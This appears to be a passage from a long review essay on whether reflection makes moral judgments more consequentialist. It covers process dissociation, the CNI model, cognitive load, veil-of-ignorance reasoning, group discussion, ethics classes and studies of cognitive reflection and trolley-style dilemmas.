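| Person | Rejects harm that does not improve the outcome | Rejects harm that improves the outcome | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A and B have the same U because their approval rates both fall by 40 percentage points when the harm does no good. B would still look more utilitarian in an ordinary experiment, since he approves of 80% of the beneficial sacrifices and A only 50%. B approves more often because he minds harm less, and he also accepts 40% of the harms that do no good. C approves of beneficial sacrifices as often as B but rejects nearly all the pointless ones.

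The method is of little use unless U and D measure different things, and there is some evidence that they do. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, found that a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised D without affecting U. Conway, in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, adds that people who cared more about being moral scored higher on both. Their ordinary answers didn't show this, because the two tendencies pushed those answers in opposite directions.

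### What effort does to sensitivity to outcomes

If deliberation produces consequentialist judgments, distracting people should lower U and leave D unchanged. Conway and Gawronski found this when they had students memorise strings of characters while judging dilemmas. It is probably the neatest result in favour of the dual-process model, but it came from only 56 people. An experiment with 28 people in each group has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.75 standard deviations or larger, and the average effect of mental effort on moral judgment seems to be much smaller.

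The 2024 meta-analysis includes this experiment in a separate analysis of U, which covers 12 studies and 2,577 people. More thought was associated with a higher U, but the pooled *g* was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.23. This estimate favors the dual-process model slightly more than the overall result of 0.06 for approval, but it is still compatible with no effect. If 0.11 is right, a randomly chosen person who thought carefully would be more sensitive to outcomes than a randomly chosen person who was hurried about 53 times in 100. A correction for publication bias as large as the ones for the overall result would remove most of this effect.

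That analysis pooled results only for U, so it cannot show whether thinking also raises D. At least one study suggests that it sometimes does. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* describes a process-dissociation experiment in which time pressure reduced D among religious participants but did not affect U.

### The CNI model

Process dissociation can't distinguish respect for moral rules from a dislike of acting. In all of its dilemmas the harm comes from acting, so a person who dislikes acting will score high on D even if he would let a child drown. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, therefore added dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action. Their CNI model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction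 (I).

Each dilemma has four versions. In one dilemma, a police officer has a suspect who is accused either of kidnapping children or of stealing paintings. In two versions the officer can torture the suspect, which a norm forbids. In the other two, the officer's partner is torturing the suspect and the officer can stop him, which a norm requires. The last column of the table shows the chance of approval if C is 0.26, N is 0.56 and I is 0.54.

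| Version | Act | Chance of approving the act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, benefits exceed costs | Torture a suspected kidnapper | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 41% |
| Norm forbids the act, costs exceed benefits | Torture a suspected art thief | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 15% |
| Norm requires the act, benefits exceed costs | Stop the torture of a suspected art thief | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 82% |
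| Norm requires the act, costs exceed benefits | Stop the torture of a suspected kidnapper | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 56% |

The reasoning is the same as before, with one more step. The person responds according to the outcome with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N. If they do neither, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I, so an I of 0.5 means no preference between acting and doing nothing. Changing the outcome changes approval by C whichever norm applies, and in the example the difference is 26 percentage points under both norms.

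The example values come from 549 people in the experiments on thinking about reasons, described below. Across all their dilemmas, those people approved of the act 41%, 15%, 83% and 56% of the time, so the model fits their answers well.

The example also shows that process dissociation can make a tendency to do nothing look like a strong aversion to harm. If the CNI equations are right, D equals N + (1 − N) × I, or 0.80 here, and much of that comes from the tendency to do nothing. Gawronski and colleagues write that a preference for inaction also lowers U in dilemmas like these, but by their own equations U equals C and doesn't depend on I.

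### Cognitive load and doing nothing

Gawronski and colleagues then ran two cognitive load experiments with 194 people each. Participants judged 24 dilemmas while memorising something hard or easy. The harder task raised I, the preference for inaction, from 0.47 to 0.52 in the first experiment and from 0.46 to 0.55 in the second, and had no significant effect on C or N. For the second experiment, the equations imply that approval of a standard sacrifice fell from about 52% to 44%, with about two-thirds of the fall due to the increase in I.

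In an ordinary experiment, that fall would have counted as support for Greene, since distracted people approved of fewer sacrifices. But by the same equations, they also became less willing to step in to prevent harm, and no familiar moral rule would justify that reluctance. Perhaps people who are struggling to remember something prefer to leave things as they are.

Load may still reduce concern for outcomes. C fell in both experiments, from 0.21 to 0.18 and from 0.21 to 0.17. Neither fall was significant, but combining the two tests gives a *p* value of about 0.07. Since C and U should be the same quantity in the standard dilemmas, these results are closer to the 2013 finding than they first appear. All three experiments point towards a drop in sensitivity to outcomes, and the larger ones suggest the drop is small.

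Studies of decision time are no more conclusive. Kroneisen and Steghaus (2021) either put people under time pressure or made them wait (199 people in total), and the hurried group had a lower C, as the dual-process model predicts. When they told another 168 people either to deliberate or to answer intuitively, C did not differ significantly between the groups. This result is weak evidence against the model, because the instruction to deliberate didn't slow people down. Those who happened to take longer were more sensitive to norms.

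### Do participants read the dilemmas as intended?

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) raised several objections to the CNI model, some of which also apply to process dissociation. One is that a bias against acting is itself deontological. The maxim "first, do no harm" gives a doctor a reason to hold back, and many deontologists think that killing is worse than letting die. If the model's I parameter measures respect for principles like these, then cognitive load made people more deontological after all.

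Gawronski and colleagues accept that a preference for inaction (I) can count as deontological, but argue that it behaves differently from N. In one of their studies, 189 people judged either whether an act was acceptable or whether they would do it themselves. Asking whether they would do it raised I from 0.44 to 0.58 and lowered N from 0.32 to 0.23. If I and N both measured a single respect for moral rules, they should have moved together. This is a good reason to measure them separately, even if both are called deontological.

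A harder objection to answer is that the dilemmas compare rules of different strength. When researchers need a dilemma in which a norm requires action, they usually have the participant stop somebody else from doing wrong. But a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs breaks a much stronger rule than a surgeon who fails to stop a colleague from doing it. Gawronski and colleagues reply that the N and I parameters will reflect any such difference. If so, the I parameter doesn't measure only a preference for inaction, because people who think prohibitions are stronger than duties to intervene will appear to prefer doing nothing.

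Stopping someone else also brings in new consequences. An officer who ignores his partner's use of torture could get into legal trouble, so he might report his partner even if he cared only about outcomes.

Baron and Goodwin suspected that many participants disagreed with the researchers about which norms and outcomes were at stake. The best sign of this would be what they called "perverse" answers, which go against both the norm and the better outcome. In one of the 2017 studies, about 30% of answers were perverse when norm and outcome favoured the same choice. The CNI model attributes such answers to a preference for action or inaction. To test their own explanation, Baron and Goodwin gave 100 people two of the original dilemmas, along with some new ones, and asked what the relevant moral rule was and which option had the better outcome. For the original dilemmas, 26% to 40% of answers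 were perverse by the researchers' classification, but only 4% to 9% were by the participants' own.

The participants' comments make the disagreement easy to understand. In one of these dilemmas, a hospital director must decide what to do about a foreign student who has a contagious virus and a weak immune system. One participant proposed flying in specialists from the student's home country.

The lower figures probably exaggerate how much people disagreed with the researchers, because people also adjust their view of a case to suit their choice. In a second experiment with another 100 people, Baron and Goodwin included dilemmas in which the norm was meant to favour one option and the outcome the other. Participants tended to say that both favoured the same option. Some were also careless, since those who answered fastest gave the most perverse answers.

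Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model describes patterns of behaviour, and that people can act in line with a norm without consciously thinking of it. They also point out that the model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model uses three quantities to describe four approval rates, so it fails mainly when outcomes matter more under one kind of norm than under the other. A good fit shows that this didn't happen, but not that participants understood the norms as the researchers did.

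Gawronski and his colleagues conceded that one dilemma was faulty. Participants had to decide whether to approve a ransom for a journalist whom guerrillas were threatening to behead, and changing the norm either made no difference to their answers or had the opposite of the intended effect. This matters because Baron and Goodwin had traced the load effect largely to a single item. When Gawronski and his colleagues dropped the ransom dilemma, load still raised I in both experiments, though only just significantly in the first (*p* = 0.046).

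Both methods also assume that norms affect an answer only when the outcome hasn't already settled it. We can't tell from the answers whether this order is right, and it can affect the results. If rejection of harm comes first instead, A's and B's sensitivities to outcomes in the earlier example are no longer equal, with A's becoming 0.8 and B's 0.5. The order mattered little for the 2017 data, where 21 of 24 comparisons came out the same way when Gawronski and his colleagues reversed it.

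According to Baron and Goodwin, the software for fitting the CNI model appears to treat every answer as independent, although each person gives dozens of them. This makes a sample look more informative than it is, so *p* values from studies that use the model are probably too small.

### Thinking about reasons

Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Gawronski used the CNI model to study what people think about, whereas earlier experiments had mostly varied how much they think. They ran three experiments, with 165 American online workers, 249 American students and 503 British online workers. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas. One group had to think of reasons to justify each answer and knew they would have to explain themselves at the end. Another group went with their gut reactions and knew they wouldn't have to explain anything.

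Thinking about reasons raised N (respect for rules) in all three experiments, from 0.40 to 0.49, from 0.56 to 0.62 and from 0.61 to 0.67. C (concern for outcomes) rose slightly in the second experiment, from 0.29 to 0.32, but not in the others. In the pooled data C was 0.26 in both groups, so there was no sign that thinking about reasons made people care more about outcomes.

The third experiment included a group who had to pause and think about their intuitions. Their N was 0.59, about the same as for people who went with their gut, which suggests that thinking has to involve reasons to have this effect. All three groups took about the same time, but the gut-reaction group spent about 27 seconds on each dilemma, including reading, so they had plenty of time to deliberate.

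Ng and colleagues put the pooled effect on N at 0.31 standard deviations, well above the average effects of mental effort on approval and on U. The change in actual answers was modest. People who thought about reasons approved of forbidden acts about two percentage points less often and of required acts about two points more often. In standard sacrificial dilemmas, approval went from 41% to 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 0.31 figure may also be too high, since it depends on standard errors from the same software that Baron and Goodwin criticised. The effect shrank a lot but did not disappear when the researchers left out five of the twelve scenarios because of doubts about their design.

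Still, the result went in the same direction in three samples, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow moral rules only because they haven't thought about them. Carelessness in the gut-reaction group wouldn't explain the result, because careless people should pay less attention to both outcomes and norms.

A rise in N means that participants objected more to acts that cause harm and supported more of the acts that prevent it, but they may have done so without reasoning about duties or rights. Ng and colleagues suggest that thinking about reasons might lead people to consider moral principles more deeply, or might make them worry about how their answers will look. People tend to think better of someone who respects moral norms, so participants who expect to explain their answers have a motive to appear to respect them. The experiments can't separate these explanations,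 because everyone who had to think of reasons also expected to give them to somebody else.

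## Experiments with arguments, discussion and teaching

People who have to give reasons for their answers seem to become slightly more attached to moral rules, but they can use only the reasons that occur to them. Reading an argument, discussing a case or taking a class may introduce considerations they would never have thought of. This is closer to what philosophers mean by reflection than spending a few extra seconds on a trolley problem. It also complicates the experiments, because researchers have to choose which argument to present.

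### Puzzles and arguments

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had some participants take the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) before judging moral dilemmas. Noticing that their first answer to a test question was wrong might make people warier of their next intuition. Taking the test first led to more pro-sacrifice answers, and people whose test answers were more reflective also gave more pro-sacrifice answers.

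FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this result and records both as failures. One was part of a project that repeated a range of studies in experimental philosophy. The other came from a collection of student replications and found that people who saw the CRT first were no more willing to sacrifice one person to save others than the other participants were. Even a reliable effect would have been ambiguous, because doing the CRT's arithmetic may simply make people more inclined to compare numbers of lives.

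The second experiment by Paxton and his colleagues used a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex that harms no one. People tend to condemn the siblings and resist any argument in their defence. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings, and some had extra time to think about it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had the extra time. This is good evidence of reasoning, because people who just wanted to please the experimenter should have accepted the weak argument as readily as the strong one.

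Herec and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment twice with Czech students, in a paper also called *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. The students had either two minutes to reflect or no time at all. Among the first 347, neither the quality of the argument nor the extra time made a difference. Among the next 717, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive, with or without the two minutes. The replication team acknowledges that the original effect may depend on the sample or the setting, but the original result is now weak evidence.

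Someone who comes to accept harmless incest has not necessarily become more consequentialist. A consequentialist might accept it because nobody suffers, and a deontologist might accept it because both adults consented and nobody's rights were violated.

Matthew Stanley and his colleagues tested in 2018 whether reasons change moral decisions. Participants chose between the two options in a dilemma, read reasons for one option or for both, and then chose again. They were more likely to switch after reading reasons against their first choice than after reading reasons for it, but the difference was small, and most kept their first answer whatever they read. They also rated the reasons on their own side more highly. Stanley and his colleagues took this as a sign of bias, though people who picked an option presumably already found the case for it stronger. Either way, the tendency to stick with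 a first choice preserves both consequentialist and non-consequentialist answers, so it doesn't make people more consequentialist.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Reasoning from behind a "veil of ignorance" seems to make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save others. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that fair principles for a society are the ones people would choose without knowing what position they would have in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, applied this to single decisions. In their version of Footbridge, participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, and said what they would want the bystander to do. They then judged the ordinary dilemma, and approved of pushing more often than people who had skipped the exercise.

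The exercise had similar effects on a medical dilemma and on a policy for self-driving cars. It also made people more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities. Choosing the more effective charity harms nobody, so greater tolerance of harm can't explain this result. Huang and her colleagues also ruled out anchoring on an earlier number or answer, practice with probabilities, and the general effect of taking other people's perspectives as explanations.

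But the exercise has a good deal of utilitarianism built into it. Let *u*₁ to *u*₆ stand for how well things go for each of the six people. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them has an expected well-being of (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₆) / 6, and whatever maximises the total also maximises this average. A completely selfish person behind the veil would therefore give the utilitarian answer. In Footbridge, she would survive with probability 5/6 if the bystander pushed and 1/6 if he didn't. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend utilitarianism in the 1950s.

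A deontologist can accept the arithmetic and still object that the man on the bridge knows who he is and never agreed to a gamble. The veil hides the facts she thinks matter, such as who is already in danger and whose body the rescuer would use. By the same reasoning, a surgeon should cut up one healthy person to save five patients, because anyone with an equal chance of being each of the six would have the same 5/6 chance of living.

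Rawls did not reach a utilitarian conclusion. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* explains that he expected people behind the veil to be cautious and make the worst position in society as good as possible, and that he gave equal basic liberties priority even over that. His rule about the worst position doesn't settle Footbridge, because the worst position is death whether or not the bystander pushes. People get a clear answer only if they treat the six positions as equally likely and try to maximise their chances of survival.

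Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics. The findings show more directly that some people, once they see the case for pushing from this angle, think it bears on what the bystander should do. These people do change their minds, but they do so after an exercise in which the utilitarian answer was also the selfish one.

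There is stronger evidence that the method reduces self-interested bias. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked people whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients. Some participants first considered which policy they would want if they did not know whether they were younger or older. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, this made people favour the young more, and older participants switched from opposing that policy to supporting it. Saving younger patients usually saves more years of life, but the policy also appeals to people who think that the old have already had their fair share. Deontologists would also approve of people no longer favouring their own age group.

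### Talking it over

People discussing a dilemma can raise arguments that the experimenter never thought of. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) gave 119 female Japanese students a case like Switch. After hearing the story, the students had five seconds to say whether they should pull the lever. They then filled in a questionnaire and answered again with no time limit. Finally, they discussed the case for about five minutes in groups of three or four and answered individually a third time. The number who would pull the lever fell from 63 (52.9%) to 52 (43.7%) and then to 44 (37.0%).

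Hashimoto and his colleagues attribute the fall to an unwillingness to take responsibility. Students who didn't want to be responsible for the one death were more likely to refuse, and this reluctance grew over the session. Agreement with statements about dignity and rights mostly didn't predict their answers. The researchers connect this with Japanese society, where they think a bad reputation hurts people more than a good one helps them, which makes doing nothing safer. They conclude that "deontological" may be the wrong word for these refusals.

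That conclusion is slightly too strong, because agreement with the statements about dignity and rights also rose, and by the end it helped predict who refused. The cultural explanation is also incomplete. The study had no comparison group from another country, and culture would more easily explain why so few students approved at the start than why the number kept falling.

The order of events may matter more. Everyone answered in the same sequence, and nobody answered three times without a discussion, so being asked repeatedly could have caused some of the change. The questionnaire is a bigger problem. Students rated its ten statements just before they gave their second answer. By the researchers' own classification, seven of the statements gave a reason not to pull the lever, such as the likelihood of regret, and three gave a reason to pull it. Some of the apparent effect of unhurried thought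 may therefore come from reading a one-sided list of arguments.

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, seem to have found the opposite. Participants judged dilemmas privately, agreed on joint answers in groups of four or five, then judged the dilemmas privately again. In one dilemma, a journalist keeps quiet about evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because the story would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Groups accepted such decisions more often than their members did privately, whether before or after the discussion. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested for the same shift in groups of language models.

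The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hashimoto's students answered individually after talking and Keshmirian's participants answered jointly. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021), the thesis that contains the same experiments, reports that discussion did not change people's private judgments. They went along with a verdict they didn't personally accept. In the second experiment, held online, people were also less anxious during and after the discussion, and Keshmirian suggests that being in a group relieves the stress of breaking a norm. Shared responsibility could explain both studies, since five people who agree on a verdict can divide the blame in a way that a student answering alone can't.

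However, if groups approve because they feel less guilty, they should care less about norms or be less reluctant to act. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* estimated the same three quantities as the CNI model (sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and reluctance to act) and found that groups differed from individuals only in being more sensitive to consequences. This is the best evidence so far that discussion itself can favour consequentialist judgment.

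Germar reports contrary evidence from two studies in *Compromising on Moral Issues*. Participants judged how acceptable each option in a dilemma was and how far morality required it. Groups tended to find both options more acceptable and less strictly required, and did not move towards the sacrifice in particular. Their members seemed to be settling on whatever nobody strongly objected to. Keshmirian's participants judged only whether the sacrifice was acceptable, so the same kind of compromise would have looked like a move towards consequentialism.

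Germar also found that groups moved towards the view that most of their members already held. If 60% of people approve of a sacrifice and random groups of five adopt their majority's view, about 68% of the groups will approve. If only 40% of people approve, about 32% of the groups will. A study would therefore find groups more consequentialist than individuals if it used sacrifices that most people approve of, and less consequentialist if it used sacrifices that most people reject.

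Discussion looks less favourable to utilitarianism when people decide how to divide resources. Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021), in *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*, had 322 people choose between an equal division, the division with the highest total, and the one that was best for the poorest recipient. Some then thought about similar choices alone and others discussed them in pairs. Discussion drew people's attention to the poorest recipient and shifted their choices towards the division that was best for that recipient. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, ten minutes of written discussion made people more egalitarian. Someone who gives priority to the poorest may still be judging by outcomes, but a utilitarian would choose the highest total.

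### Ethics classes

Teaching can last longer than an experiment, and researchers can check whether it changes behavior. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the students learned about the ethics of eating meat. They read an article in which James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The rest read an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Each class discussed its article for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a film on their topic.

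Before the experiment, Cokelet and Singer expected the students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, partly because philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating about as much of it.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat ethics agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others, and receipts from campus restaurants showed that they bought less meat. The team found similar results in a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), where agreement rose from 37% before the class to 54% after. The table shows the share of food purchases that contained meat before and after the class. The last column leaves out snacks and other cheap items.

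| Group | All purchases | Purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| First study, charity class | 28% to 29% | 52% to 52% |
| First study, meat class | 28% to 25% | 52% to 45% |
| Second study, no class | 31% to 30% | 52% to 53% |
| Second study, meat class with film | 30% to 21% | 51% to 37% |
| Second study, meat class without film | 30% to 25% | 50% to 47% |

The second study also tested whether the film or the teachers' example was responsible. The film, which included footage from factory farms, made no difference to students' stated beliefs. Students who didn't see it still bought less meat overall, although the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). Most of the teachers were not vegetarians, and their students cut back about as much as the vegetarians' students. So an article and a discussion are probably enough to change some people's behaviour.

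Still, the receipts covered only a minority of the students, and opinions predicted purchases poorly. In the first study the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying it was −0.13, so opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Some students may have eaten less meat because the reading disgusted them, or because they thought their classmates were cutting back. The effect may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil and others at another Californian college, where economics students heard about the climate and health effects of meat. Their meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly the old level by the end of the year.

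Rachels's argument compares suffering with pleasure, as a utilitarian would, but students didn't have to accept utilitarianism to find the argument persuasive. Tom Regan, who believed in animal rights, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, also objected to the way people treat farm animals. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic partly because philosophers who write about it largely agree, and partly because they thought Californian students' opinions on it were unsettled.

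Singer's article is a better test, since Singer asks readers to give a distant stranger's life far more weight than their own comforts. Students who studied it were no more likely than those who had studied meat to call luxury spending unethical, and they agreed less that they planned to avoid it, averaging −0.33 against 0.04 on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers suggest that the article may have backfired or made students realise how much they would have to give up, because Singer counts even restaurant meals as luxuries. The meat class might also have made its students more willing to make sacrifices in general. The researchers can't rule this out, because the study had no group that took neither class.

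None of these experiments fairly tested whether argument favours consequentialism, which would require giving people equally good arguments on both sides and seeing which side gained. The veil exercise supports the utilitarian answer and led more people to give it, while Hashimoto's questionnaire mostly listed reasons to refuse, and fewer students approved after reading it. When arguments move people at all, they probably move them towards whatever the arguments favour. Singer's article shows that even this has limits, since students who would give up some meat would not give up their luxuries.

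## Whether reflective people judge differently

If reflection makes people more consequentialist, people who habitually check their first impressions should judge moral dilemmas differently from everyone else. Psychologists test this by giving people a measure of reflectiveness and a set of dilemmas, then correlating the scores. This method captures lasting habits that a short experiment can't create. But researchers can't randomly assign people to be reflective, so anything else that sets reflective people apart could explain a difference in their judgments.

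### Measuring reflectiveness

The most popular measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Besides the bat-and-ball problem, one of its questions is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so 100 machines also need only 5. The questions are harder than they look. *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Baron, Scott and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 32% to 38% of people in its samples solved the bat-and-ball problem.

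Other tests use logic problems instead of sums. Suppose all flowers have petals, and roses have petals. Does it follow that roses are flowers? It doesn't, because something could have petals without being a flower, but many people say it does because they know roses are flowers. Psychologists call these belief-bias problems.

Questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves. The Need for Cognition scale measures how much they enjoy thinking, for example whether they would like a life full of puzzles. The Actively Open-minded Thinking scale measures whether they think people should look for evidence against their own beliefs, and Faith in Intuition measures how much they trust their hunches. Intelligence tests measure how well people can reason, whether or not they usually do.

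These measures of reflection correlate modestly at best, so a person can count as reflective on one test and not on another. In *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, Gouiran and Cova (2024) found that CRT scores correlated with belief-bias scores at 0.38 in one sample and 0.15 in another, and with open-minded thinking at −0.02.

Psychologists also disagree about whether the CRT's trick answers matter. Baron and colleagues wrote similar problems without a tempting wrong answer, and these predicted moral judgments and open-mindedness about as well as the CRT did. They concluded that high scorers may approach every problem more carefully from the start, rather than overrule an intuition. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024) reports that an eight-question CRT had more predictive power than an equally hard maths test without tempting answers, which suggests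 that including such answers lets the test measure something extra. If Baron and his colleagues are right about moral judgment, a correlation with the CRT would not confirm Greene's theory that people approve of sacrifices by overriding an emotional reaction.

### How strong the link is

In 2012 Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported a correlation of 0.39 between CRT scores and pro-sacrifice answers. They had only 41 people for this analysis, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.62. Later researchers found correlations of 0.15, 0.00 and 0.08 in samples of 246 to 316 people. Weighted by sample size, the four results average about 0.09. If that average is right, someone with an above-average CRT score has about a 53% chance of being more approving of the sacrifice than average.

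Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough case for a link in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*. They ran eight studies and reported 4,204 participants, although the samples they list add up to 3,411. Two of the studies used ordinary dilemmas. For one, in 2017, they wrote to people who had judged dilemmas on a Harvard website at some point since 2005, and 1,127 of them filled in questionnaires or solved logic problems. In the other, 109 people took a six-question CRT in a laboratory. More reflective people approved of slightly more sacrifices on every measure except Need for Cognition, but the average correlation was not significant.

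A third study scanned the brains of 50 people. Those who approved of more sacrifices had a thicker right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in one part of that region, which neuroscientists associate with planning and reasoning. This is weak support, because the region does many things and 50 people is a small sample for a search across the whole brain.

The other five studies, with 2,125 people, used process dissociation, which separates sensitivity to outcomes (U) from rejection of harm (D). One gave each participant either a questionnaire, the CRT or logic problems. The other four used a game that measures planning without asking people to describe themselves. In one version, players choose between spaceships that fly to planets where aliens hand out treasure. Each round begins with one of two pairs of ships, and in each pair one ship goes to the red planet and one to the other planet. After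 doing well on the red planet, a player can simply pick the same ship when it next appears, but a player who remembers where all the ships go will also pick the red planet's ship from the other pair. Some participants played a version with doors and electric shocks for an imaginary victim.

More reflective people had a higher U, and on average their D was no different. Patil and colleagues conclude that reflective people approve of sacrifices because they care more about the outcome, not because they mind harm less. This is the best evidence for the dual-process model in the personality research, but the correlation between reflection and U is weak. Only some of the tests correlated significantly with U on their own, and given the sample sizes, the others probably correlated with it at less than about 0.15. The tests' correlations with D also varied much more than chance would explain, so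 the average of zero may combine positive and negative correlations.

Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, found that CRT scores correlated positively with U, and repeated the result in two further studies. Reflectiveness is probably related to sensitivity to outcomes, at least on certain tests, but the cause of this relationship is harder to establish.

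### Seeing the better outcome

More intelligent people don't seem to give more pro-sacrifice answers, though we would expect them to if reflective people were just better at working out which option has the better outcome. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, gave intelligence tests and dilemmas to 675 people in three studies. Belgian students had 12 minutes to solve as many of 45 logic problems as they could, and American online workers took a ten-word vocabulary test. The average correlation between intelligence and pro-sacrifice answers was −0.02.

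They also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were 7.2 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. That figure depends on the size of the positive correlation being tested, which they assumed would be about 0.24 on average. The evidence against a correlation of 0.1, which is closer to what CRT studies find, is much weaker. Results varied a good deal across the three studies, and by a rough calculation the 95% interval around their average correlation runs from −0.16 to 0.12.

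Still, comparing five lives with one takes so little effort that it would be odd if intelligence mattered much here. Bostyn and colleagues reply that the hard part of a trolley problem is weighing the outcome against the moral rules one would break to bring it about, and that intelligence might have helped with that.

Bostyn and his colleagues infer that the motivation to think matters rather than the ability. But they didn't measure motivation, and Need for Cognition, the most direct measure of it, has predicted judgments poorly in other studies. It was the one exception to the positive trend in the ordinary dilemmas that Patil and his colleagues used, and Gouiran and Cova found a correlation of only 0.01 between it and approval of classic sacrifices. Bostyn and his colleagues also suggest that motivated people take longer, so that their first emotional reaction fades, but the experiments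 that made people wait give little support to this.

### Sums and body counts

The CRT's questions involve arithmetic, and so do most sacrificial dilemmas. A person who likes numbers might do well on the test and pay more attention to the number of lives at stake. Nick Byrd and Paul Conway tested this in *Not all who ponder count costs* (2019) by comparing the CRT with logic problems. Arithmetic reflection predicted only U, while logical reflection predicted both U and D. In *Upon Reflection, Ep. 2*, Byrd says that mathematical information may influence pro-sacrifice answers more than reflection does. He suggests in Florida State University's *Making sense of morality* that people who reject harm may be reflecting on the logical effects of a moral rule.

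Other evidence goes against the idea that numbers explain the link. Baron and colleagues wrote dilemmas in which following a rule leads to a worse outcome but nobody has to compare numbers of deaths. Among 82 people, scores on a mixture of arithmetic and logic problems correlated at 0.23 with outcome-based answers to these dilemmas and at 0.05 with outcome-based answers to dilemmas about numbers. In another sample of 96, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.16. These samples are small, but if numbers were the whole explanation, the correlations should be higher for the dilemmas about numbers.

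Gouiran and Cova then gave Byrd and Conway's dilemmas to 428 people. In one pair, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and baby only by swerving into an old woman in the useful version, or into a group of schoolchildren in the pointless version. The table shows how each measure correlated with people's answers. Correlations between about −0.1 and 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Useful harm is appropriate | Useful harm is a duty | Pointless harm is appropriate | U | D |
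|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Belief-bias problems | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Faith in Intuition | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

People who were good at logic were no more willing than others to approve of useful harm. They had a much higher U because they rejected more of the pointless harm. They may have done so out of concern for outcomes, or because they read the stories properly. The average participant approved of about three of the ten pointless harms, and it is hard to believe that so many people really think a driver should hit several schoolchildren to save two people.

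When Gouiran and Cova excluded everyone who had approved of more than three pointless harms, the correlation between logic and U fell from 0.35 to 0.24, and that between logic and D fell from 0.25 to zero. Careful reading may therefore explain why logical reflection seemed to predict respect for rules. But it can't fully explain the average result in Patil and his colleagues' studies, because if U rises while D stays the same, the equations imply that most of the change comes from approving of more useful harm.

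The CRT results were the opposite of Byrd and Conway's. High scorers approved slightly more of both useful and pointless harm, and their U was no higher than other participants'. This looks more like a relaxed attitude to harm than a concern for outcomes.

### Allowing a sacrifice or requiring it

Standard utilitarianism requires sacrificing one person to save five, rather than merely permitting it. Most researchers ask only whether the sacrifice is acceptable, so they can't tell a utilitarian from someone who thinks either choice is acceptable.

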